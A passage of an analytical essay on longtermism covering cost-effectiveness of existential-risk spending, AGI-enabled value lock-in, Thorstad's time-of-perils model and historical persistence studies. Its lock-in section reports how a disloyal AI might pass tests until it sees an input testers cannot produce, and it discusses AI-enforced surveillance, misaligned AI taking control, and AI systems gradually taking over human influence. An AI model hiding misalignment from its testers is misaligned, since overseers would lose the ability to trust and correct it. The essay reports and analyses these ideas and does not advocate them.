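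The choice of cost figure is enough to reverse the result on the restricted estimate. Newberry gives a figure of around $70 million for 2013 but puts the total to date at about $600 million, which he uses in his calculation. With the larger figure and a future of 10^14 lives, the programme costs about $18,000 for each life saved, or about 0.006 lives per $100, which is worse than bednets. The smaller figure may be fairer, because the survey had found nearly all the largest asteroids by 2012 and much of the later money presumably went on finding smaller ones.

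The effect of judgement calls is even clearer in the estimates for finding the remaining asteroids. Newberry estimates just under $1,800 per life, while Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply $3 million or more, although both calculations start from the same 1 in 150 million. Newberry treats that number as the risk of extinction and assumes that the work could remove all of it. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the risk of an impact, then allow for the chance that people would survive and the chance that a warning would not help. Those two adjustments change the result by a factor of 2,000.

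None of the important inputs for AI is a measurement. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, each with a median answer of 5%. They acknowledge that people who choose to work on such risks are likely to rate them highly, though they think this is less of a problem for the survey of AI researchers. Both surveys measure what researchers believe, and those beliefs could all be wrong in the same direction. The claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes is their own estimate and isn't based on a survey.

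With 10^14 future lives, $1 billion spent on AI risk matches the same spending on bednets if it reduces the risk by 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate a reduction 4,000 times larger, which leaves a lot of room for error. However, they also consider a sceptic's numbers. If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves only 0.001 lives and bednets are 25 times better. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable, but accept that the issue is contentious and that better quantitative work on it is particularly important.

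There is some reason to lower such estimates. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that when probabilities are "squishy", we should perhaps start out fairly confident that any one choice has an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects. Weak evidence should then change our estimates only a little. They make this point about attempts to improve values and institutions, but it applies equally to the 1% figure for AI. The AI row of the table has the largest numbers and the weakest evidence, as we would expect if people were overestimating. The true figure could still be higher than the one for bednets, since cutting the restricted estimate by a factor of 1,000 leaves 0.1 lives per $100, four times the bednet figure.

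Nobody can confidently fill in a comparable row for the long-run trajectory argument. Greaves and Tarsney say it seems nearly impossible to give a remotely objective estimate of the value of trying to permanently improve humanity's values or institutions. They point out that cultural and institutional improvements lack the clear mechanism that makes extinction last. In the formula, people can argue about the yearly value of a reform, but they have almost no basis for estimating the loss rate.

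### One person's share

Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist named Shivani, who has far less than $1 billion to give, and suggest that her contribution is roughly proportional to her donation. If $1 billion reduced some risk by 1 in 120,000, then $10,000 would reduce it by 1 in 12 billion. The good she could do in the near term, such as by buying bednets, shrinks in the same proportion, so the comparison between the two options stays about the same.

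Shivani's $10,000 might make no difference, but it can still have value in expectation. Suppose a research group hires another person each time it raises another $200,000. Most $10,000 gifts won't lead to a hire, but if Shivani doesn't know how close the group is to its next threshold, her gift has about a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that reaches it. In expectation, that chance is worth a twentieth of a hire.

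The proportional rule would overstate her share if large sums were more effective per dollar than small ones. Greaves and MacAskill think the opposite is more likely. Sensible funders pay for the best projects first, so later money goes to worse ones, and researchers have observed diminishing returns in many fields. Another objection, that her chance of making a difference is too tiny for expected value to be a good guide, would apply to the decision rule rather than to the way of counting her share.

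Shivani also has to consider what would happen without her gift. If another donor would have covered the gap, her gift in effect pays for whatever that donor does with the money instead. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics faces a comparison similar but not identical to a donor's. The graduate's leverage in a given job depends on how much better they would do it than the person who would otherwise have been hired, and on what that person would go on to do instead.

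We cannot find a group's leverage by adding up the leverage of its members. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if ten officials all sign it. If all ten sign, each can truthfully claim the treaty's whole value, because it would have failed without their signature, but together they produced only one treaty. If eleven officials are willing to sign and only ten signatures are needed, nobody makes a difference alone. Each person should still ask what changes if they act, but a government or foundation planning for everyone should count the treaty once.

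### What happens as a field grows

We can't infer what the hundredth billion dollars would achieve from an estimate for the next $1 billion. Greaves and Tarsney consider a model with logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of the total spent adds the same amount of value. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed such a law for the growth of scientific knowledge. Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that it holds approximately for many kinds of problem, as long as the spending is neither very small nor very large. If it holds, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, so multiplying that total by ten cuts the value of an extra dollar to a tenth.

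Greaves and Tarsney use the model to work out how much the world should spend on reducing existential risk. They assume that it currently spends about $1 billion a year on this, or 0.001% of world output, and spends the rest on present consumption, which also has logarithmic returns. They compare the value of an extra dollar spent on reducing risk with the value of an extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year.

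- If the dollar spent on risk is worth 10 times as much, spending has to rise tenfold, to 0.01% of output, before the two are equal. It takes about 4% of world output to give everyone $500 a year. The best split therefore has 400 dollars of consumption for every dollar spent on risk, so risk reduction gets slightly less than 0.25% of output.
- If it is worth 10,000 times as much, the two become equal when spending on risk reaches 10% of output. The best ratio is then 10 to 4 in favour of risk reduction, which gets about 71% of everything the world produces. Each person has about $3,570 a year to live on.

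Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less and others believe it is 10,000 or more. They consider the evidence for logarithmic returns far from conclusive. But the example shows that two people can agree about the next donation and disagree completely about how much society should spend on the long term. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the world of 2021 spent far too little. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

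Asteroid detection shows how quickly returns can fall. On the main estimate, each $100 spent on the original survey was worth 500 million lives, while Greaves and MacAskill put the value of further detection at 300,000 lives per $100. The survey had reassured astronomers about most of the large asteroids, which cut the estimated risk a hundredfold, and finding the rest would cost about 17 times as much as the survey had. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate could be out of date for a similar reason. At the time, they described the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as small and knew of only one major foundation focused on the problem, which spent less than $30 million a year on it. If the field has grown and returns diminish, a donor today should expect less from each dollar than they calculated, unless the risk or our understanding of how to reduce it has also grown.

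Crowding is a particular problem for the long-run trajectory argument. Greaves and Tarsney observe that enormous numbers of talented people have been trying to change human values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. One more reformer adds little to an effort that large, and some of the others are pushing the opposite way. Some broad improvements are less crowded, though. Greaves and Tarsney consider long-term forecasting quite neglected, and many health systems in poor countries badly short of money.

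## How an intelligence explosion could make outcomes permanent

Changing how an intelligence explosion turns out does little for the distant future unless the outcome lasts. Karnofsky called the claim that it would last a weak point in his own case, and acknowledged that he had only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, not an in-depth technical report. Riedel later wrote a much more thorough paper with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

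Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence or, strictly speaking, an intelligence explosion. The explosion matters because MacAskill expects it to bring about the relevant inventions within years or decades, so a wide-open future could quite suddenly become fairly predictable. Finnveden and colleagues mostly address what would be feasible, and only briefly what people would choose to do.

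### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterward. Far fewer possibilities then have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction fits this definition. So would a wave of independent settlers leaving for space in different directions, if it made global coordination permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about "global value lock-in", after which anyone powerful is likely to hold values from a much narrower range than before.

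They judge how likely something is to last from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't foresee random things such as the weather. If they relied on our own knowledge instead, we could "lock in" a feature of the future merely by learning more about it.

Other writers define lock-in differently. Under one definition collected in *What is lock-in*, a property is locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* requires that key aspects of a civilisation's future be "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. It is hard to say whether a being can do something if it has been designed not to want to.

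In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill calls their definition of "lock-in" the best he knows, but he finds the term awkward because it suggests a trap, while one of his central cases is a group of rulers who could change society but never will. An event can also settle a lot about the future while governments keep changing. If either the United States or China became dominant after aligned superintelligence was created, its system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, yet which country had won might still matter in the long run. The definition also doesn't specify how much uncertainty has to disappear, so there is no sharp line between a lock-in and a weaker influence.

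So MacAskill prefers to ask whether an effect has persistent path-dependence, which requires three things:

- The effect could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently.
- If civilisation lasts a long time, the effect should last for a meaningful fraction of that time.
- The effect should change how good we expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

These conditions are closer to what the inflection-point argument needs. A world government that permanently fixed one official language would lock something in, but we would have no reason to expect people's lives to go better or worse as a result. The requirement that history could have gone differently also matters. Finnveden and colleagues think that all institutions willing to reflect deeply on philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, for instance because there are moral truths to discover.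 In that case the final outcome would last, but influencing the starting point would make no lasting difference.

### A constitution that AI enforces

The most detailed mechanism concerns a power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. MacAskill begins with a country, company, alliance or world government that has become militarily dominant after the invention of AGI. It could then take four steps:

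1. Align an AGI with the text, so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police system might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal systems, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
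4. Reload the original from time to time, and use it to check that the systems now at work, which will have learned and changed, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Storing copies is probably the easiest part. A simple form of digital error correction keeps several copies of the data and uses the value that most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about a given digit, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five copies about once in 100,000. The copies need to be far apart so that their errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues add that a stored mind preserves far more than a text can. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a new technology,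 but a stored AGI could answer questions about cases that the drafters of a constitution never imagined.

Enforcement has always depended on people. A coup usually needs soldiers to join in or stand aside, and an army and police made up of AI systems loyal to the regime would do neither. As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AGI watching each person. They estimate that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year, so the scheme depends on computing becoming much cheaper. They expect that it will, and they doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

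Checking that a system stays loyal is harder. A system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, testing them in simulated crises, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could run several copies of the original system, brief each differently, and compare their answers. A disloyal system might still behave well until it saw an input the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The institution would then have to supervise the system whenever such an input appeared, or learn to read its internal workings. As a last resort, it could ban arguments that cause problems, or stop philosophical or technological progress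 altogether.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in the claims about storing values and defending the institution, but less sure about aligning AGI and keeping it aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while stagnating completely. The evidence for permanence is therefore better for a rigid regime than for a society in which people keep arguing and inventing things.

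### Rulers and populations that stay the same

Death has always limited how long anyone can impose their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also greatly extend biological lives.

It is unclear how much long life alone would help a regime last. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power for other reasons before they die of old age, in which case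 immortality would help them much more once they had dealt with rivals and rebels.

Values can outlast the people who hold them if each generation passes them on unchanged. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without surveillance because the population would sincerely approve of him. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if ordinary people made sure that their successors shared their moral views. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, choosing the next generation's values could stop it.

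People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to stay certain whatever the evidence, and a party member could choose permanent loyalty to prove their commitment. MacAskill thinks there might be social pressure to do this, for example to adopt a permanent horror of views that the community condemns. Some preferences tend to last because they include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting to. These choices would affect the distant future mainly if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

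### Fewer shocks

A regime can keep its values perfectly and still lose power to something it didn't foresee. New inventions have often upset old arrangements, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill argues that this source of disruption would end at technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything they could discover. It would weaken before then, as fewer inventions remained to be made. Rulers with very advanced AI could also predict droughts and epidemics, and would be less likely to lose power by mistake.

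Competition between countries and ideologies is another source of change, and a global concentration of power could end it. MacAskill counts a world dictatorship as persistently path-dependent, because a dictator would probably want to stay in power and would never have to defend his views against critics. The future would not be completely settled, since the dictator might still give up power or reconsider his values. MacAskill also thinks people who seize that much power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A world government without a dictator could also last a long time, since it would have no rivals.

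Even if several powers remain, the outcome could last if defence were much easier than attack. Earlier periods like that ended when attackers learned to overcome castles and trenches, but in space the advantage might be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that star systems appear to be easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. Such probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade and build an industrial base on arrival.

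If the first group to reach a star could claim it, the most powerful groups at the time would own nearly everything from then on, and if governments auctioned the stars, the richest groups would. Either way, a rule agreed within a few years would affect the distribution of power for as long as the owners chose to keep their stars. But whether they could keep them depends on the weapons and defences available at technological maturity, about which there is very little evidence.

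### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could secure a million years of power in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of keeping power for only ten years. They use those ten years to find ways to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On his account, the point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

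A regime is much more likely to last if its yearly risk of collapse keeps falling, as some invented numbers illustrate. If a regime has a 10% chance of collapsing every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. Suppose the 10% risk instead applies to periods that start at a decade and double in length each time. The regime then has about a 1 in 6 chance of lasting more than a million years, because that takes only 17 periods. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never collapsing. The argument depends on the yearly risk continuing to fall. If a regime gets better at suppressing rebels but no better at handling new technology, its risk might stop falling after a few periods.

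Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process and point out that it is easier to start, because the leaders wouldn't need to commit all the resources, have all the technology, or know exactly which values they wanted to preserve at the beginning. The process also doesn't require a tyrant. Humanity as a whole could first make extinction and conquest very unlikely, then spend centuries deciding what to do with the future and slowly become more settled in its opinions.

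MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, a judgement based on all these mechanisms. He cites forecasts of when AGI will arrive but gives no calculation for this figure. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with an equal chance of each. The variance would fall by a third, on average, if there were a one in three chance that this century settled the matter completely. It would also fall by a third if the century moved the odds of a good future to either 79% or 21% without settling the matter. Someone could accept this second version without believing that anything will become permanent.

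### Reasons for doubt

History gives little reason to expect that anyone can build something permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that past flux doesn't have to continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that flux can end in a stable state, but it isn't evidence that history will end in one. The argument therefore depends on whether the particular causes of instability can be removed. Finnveden and colleagues discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion, without claiming that the list is complete, and explain how a dominant power with AGI could remove each of them.

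They also argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. That is a reason to expect lock-in at some point, but the inflection-point argument depends on it happening soon. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, the chance of lock-in this century would be less than 10%.

Rulers may also not want permanence. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. MacAskill replies that people have long tried to suppress rival values, from Pope Innocent III's 1209 crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. He adds that power is useful whatever one values, and that declining to entrench good values could even seem reckless if fascists might take over later. These examples show that rulers want to keep power and destroy their opponents,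 but they are weaker evidence that rulers care what happens in a million years. The reply is stronger when combined with escape velocity, because then each ruler only has to want a little more security than they have now. After an intelligence explosion, leaders might want that just to survive the upheaval.

Another objection is that people who fear lock-in seem to assume that AI alignment will succeed, though many of them also fear that it will fail. Finnveden and colleagues answer that lock-in requires only an easier form of alignment. The systems could be no smarter than people, and a dominant institution could work slowly and use very inefficient methods, since it could ban any competing AI. If alignment failed anyway, they expect that misaligned AI systems would rule the world, but they don't discuss whether such a world would be stable. Humanity could lose control permanently while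 the values of the AI systems in charge kept changing, so how good or bad that outcome would be in the long run needs a separate argument.

Hanson doubts that anyone could get rid of all rivals. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says that MacAskill must be imagining a power with stable values that imposes its will everywhere for ever, and that only Bostrom's scenario of sudden self-improvement, which Hanson doubts, seems remotely capable of producing one. MacAskill's 2025 essay describes routes to lock-in that don't require a single ruler, such as treaties between countries that AI systems enforce on both sides, and territory in space that can be defended permanently. It also argues that one power could become dominant without a sudden leap, because a small lead could grow into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion. Each of these possibilities depends on technology that doesn't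 exist yet.

If competition continues, perhaps nobody will be able to choose the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "value erosion", in which people gradually hand control of governments, culture and the economy to more capable AI systems. Each step is voluntary, but countries that refuse fall behind, and humans end up with very little influence. This outcome could last, but it is much less clear that a particular law or donation today would change it.

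Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the whole Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also regard aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent arrangement. But a billion years is a thousand times longer than humanity survives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, so this objection limits how large the future could be but barely weakens the argument. Natural disasters are an even smaller threat. An AI civilisation could use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about cyberattacks, because a single attack might bring down a very centralised world when a more divided one would survive.

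### Thorstad's condition

Survival needs separate treatment because preventing extinction today doesn't prevent it later. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad showed how much this matters, using a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, and that nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

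Suppose someone cuts this century's extinction risk *r* by a fraction *f*, a reduction of *fr*, and leaves later risk unchanged. If humanity survives as a result, it gains this century and all those expected to follow, together worth *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Because *r* cancels out, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is.

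For example, a 1% cut in a 20% risk lowers it by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplied by a future of five centuries, that is a gain of 0.01 of a century's value. A 1% cut in a 2% risk lowers it by a tenth as much but protects a future ten times as long, so the gain is the same. A persistently high risk is therefore not a reason to care more about the long-term future, though people who say the risk is very high often treat it as one.

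We can apply this to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that spending $1 billion on AI risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. On their restricted estimate of 10,000 future centuries, each $100 would save 100 lives. If the total risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, there would be five centuries to save instead, and each $100 would save 0.05 lives. That is only twice as good as bednets, and a fifth of the benefit would come in the present century.

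Thorstad considers several ways to defend the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but still not an astronomical amount. At 20% risk per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century if value grows linearly, and 4.5 times as much if it grows with the square of time. Even an action that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

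What does work is the time of perils view, provided that the danger ends soon and leaves very little risk behind. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level *s*, so that a safe future is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Thorstad's formula for the gain from cutting this century's risk is:

Gain = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *f* × value of the safe future

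With *r* = 20%, *f* = 1%, one dangerous century and a later risk of one in a million, the first part is 0.002 of a century. The second part is 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 2,000 centuries. The same 1% cut is therefore worth about 200,000 times as much as under constant risk. The next table applies the formula to other cases and lists the gains in centuries' worth of value.

| Risk per century afterwards | One dangerous century | Five dangerous centuries | Twenty dangerous centuries |
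| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (no fall) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| One in a million | 2,000 | 820 | 29 |

The danger has to end soon because humanity must survive all of it to benefit. In the later journal version, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left. (Both versions contain a slip. They say that a 10% cut is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, but the formula and Thorstad's own table give 16.)

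Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united, but gives few details. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, its government would have twenty times as many people to protect, but Thorstad thinks the argument needs a far larger effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. His model treats consumption as the source of the danger, though, while most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 overall.

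### What must hold afterwards

Thorstad deliberately leaves out one way the time of perils might end: AI might put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. The mechanisms for lock-in could therefore bring about the end to the perils that his model requires. An institution that could enforce a constitution forever could presumably also stop people from building a weapon that could kill everyone. But survival would then depend on the same untested technology as the preservation of values, and humanity could lose both if the control failed.

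Stability also has to be extraordinarily reliable. With a risk of one in a million per century, a civilisation lasts a hundred million years on average. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years. If the average were one million, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 per century, and the 1% cut in the example would be worth about 20 centuries instead of 2,000. That is still a large gain, but its size depends heavily on how long "permanent" is taken to mean.

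If humanity survives either way and the question is how well people live, an action has a lasting effect only if both the better and the worse outcome would last. Imagine a tyranny that would last a million years, and a free society that would last a thousand years on average before turning into the same tyranny. Preventing the tyranny today would gain only about a thousand years of freedom.

A rigid regime is probably easier to make stable than an open society, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that would resist all changes except those made through processes its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They think some such stability may be necessary to stop someone from locking in bad values later. But the institution would have to let people change their minds about almost everything, while keeping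 the chance minute in any century that they would vote, or be persuaded, to give up that freedom.

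## How an effect could last without an inflection point

If no near-term event settles humanity's future, a change we make now isn't locked in and has to survive whatever later generations do. Surviving for a million years seems very unlikely, but the long-run trajectory argument doesn't require anyone to be confident that the change will last.

Suppose a reformer is 99% sure that a new institution has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, which would give it an average life of 100 years. The reformer thinks there is a 1% chance that the yearly risk is instead one in a million, which would give it an average life of a million years. The institution's expected lifetime is then about 10,100 years, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely possibility. Evidence that most reforms fade therefore does not refute the argument, but the reformer needs some evidence for the 1% figure.

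An effect can also persist in expectation without keeping the world in any particular state. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines that the quality of a society's moral values moves at random, with equal chances of going up or down. If someone pushes it up one step today, its expected level is one step higher at every later time, even though nothing holds the society there. The effect lasts only if nothing pulls the society back towards its usual level. It also eventually fades if values have a best and a worst possible level, because the starting point then matters less and less.

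### Ord's four changes

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works out how much different kinds of lasting change would be worth. The total value of the future is the area under the curve described earlier, or the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. This assumes we can assign value to particular times and add it up, which excludes some moral views, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

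The examples in the table use an invented future in which humanity lasts another million years. The present year is worth 1 unit, the average year 8 and the final year 10, so the whole future is worth 8 million units. The formulas assume that humanity ends on the same date whatever we do.

| Change | Definition | Added value | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advancement | Everything happens a fixed time sooner | (final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced | One year sooner: 9 units |
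| Speed-up | Progress runs *g* times as fast from now on | (final value per year − average value per year) × (1 − 1/*g*) × duration | 1% faster: about 19,800 units |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount | amount × duration | 0.01 units a year: 10,000 units |
| Enhancement | Every year is *g* times as good | (*g* − 1) × average value per year × duration | 1% better: 80,000 units |

The advancement is worth little because its value doesn't depend on how long the future is. If humanity lasted a billion years instead of a million, with the same values per year, getting everything a year sooner would still add 9 units, but the other three changes would be worth a thousand times more than before. Ord suggests that advancing all progress by a year might take an effort comparable to everyone alive working for a year. In the example, raising humanity's chance of surviving the near future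 by about one part in a million would do as much good as that advancement.

Enhancements are the most promising of the four for the long-run trajectory argument, because their value scales with both the length and the quality of the future. The value of reducing near-term existential risk does too. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, which makes it as good as a 1.25% enhancement.

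An improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would otherwise never have happened, and most inventions, like Edison's light bulb, would have come later anyway. The same applies to speed-ups. Farming sped up human progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably achieved only an advancement. The phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, is a better candidate for a real speed-up. A gain is most likely to be real when someone saves something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art, from destruction.

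Ord thinks the enhancements that best meet this condition may be improvements to humanity's values made before those values become locked in. If so, the best examples of enhancement depend on a later inflection point. A defender of the pure trajectory argument has to find other improvements that later generations would neither undo nor make for themselves.

### Progress and the end of humanity

People often defend scientific and economic progress by arguing that life has been getting better, so reaching each stage sooner makes every later year better. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that this argument depends on how humanity ends. If the Sun or an asteroid ends human history on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year removes one year at the present quality of life and adds one at the final quality. This is the gain of 9 units in the invented future.

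People might instead destroy themselves with some technology soon after inventing it. If all progress comes a year sooner, so does that invention. Humanity then goes through the same stages but spends one year less at the present quality of life, a loss of 1 unit. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. A permanent 1% speed-up would be much worse, losing about 79,200 units in the example, because people would spend less time at every stage.

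Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives so far, but they can't rule out that it has also shortened humanity's future. Advancing progress can still be worthwhile even if it probably has that effect. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress by a year gains the value of nine present years if humanity's end date is fixed, and loses the value of one if the end also comes a year earlier. The expected value is positive if the chance of a fixed date is above 10%.

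An intermediate possibility is that some dangers threaten us only while we remain at a certain stage, so moving through it faster would reduce our time at risk. Progress could also protect us from natural disasters, but Ord notes that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so there is little to remove. He finds it more promising to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, such as moral and institutional progress ahead of dangerous technology. That would change where humanity is going as well as how soon it gets there. It might also mean slowing some science down, which most advocates of progress would not welcome.

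### What history shows

A historical change supports the long-run trajectory argument only if it lasted and could easily have failed to happen.

MacAskill's main example in *What We Owe the Future* is the abolition of slavery. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he argues that economic growth would not necessarily have ended slavery. Slave plantations were still profitable when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it agreed to pay the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The Quakers, a small religious group, contributed a great deal to the British campaign for abolition. The Netherlands, another rich trading country, had no popular movement on the same scale and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

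This makes it plausible that abolition could have come much later, but it is harder to show that it might never have come. If other reformers would have succeeded a century later, the abolitionists did enormous good for the people they freed, but in Ord's terms they brought an improvement forward rather than making a permanent one. The Nazi and Soviet governments used forced labour on a huge scale in the twentieth century, which shows that industrial societies don't automatically give it up, but also that the abolitionists' achievement was not secure.

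The Indian caste system is a proposed example of an institution that has lasted much longer. In *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, Moorjani and colleagues (2013) estimated from DNA that populations in India mixed between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago, and that afterwards people mostly married within their own group. Marriage between castes is still rare. If the genetic evidence reflects caste, a social rule has outlasted many governments without any central power to enforce it everywhere. However, historians disagree about how much the system changed under British rule, and nobody could have predicted its effects on people's welfare two thousand years ahead.

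Economists have tried to measure persistence more exactly. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) studies a system of forced labour that Spain ran in the Andes from 1573 to 1812. Communities inside a boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside the boundary with places just outside it. About two centuries after the system ended, households inside consumed around 25% less, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

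In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people had killed Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns that had Jewish communities but no such killings. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval killings. The connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that attitudes last longest where few outsiders arrive. If so, attitudes may not last as long in a more connected world as they did in past centuries.

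Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raised a statistical objection to this kind of research. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Kelly examined 27 persistence studies and replaced the historical variable in each with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly across the map. For most of the studies, the artificial data often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. This means that many of the original effects are much less certain than the published significance levels imply, though it doesn't prove them false.

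Even if we accept every result, an effect that has lasted centuries is weak evidence that effects can last millions of years, just as an institution's 200-year survival is only weak evidence of a low loss rate. An effect of a kind that lasts a thousand years on average has a 55% chance of surviving for 600, so observing an effect survive that long less than doubles the odds that it is of a kind that lasts a million years rather than a thousand. Researchers are also more likely to study a piece of history if its effects are still visible, so the published cases overrepresent effects that lasted. The evidence does count against the claim that all social effects vanish within a few generations, and that is enough to matter if an inflection point comes within a few centuries.

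### Tarsney's model of nullifying events

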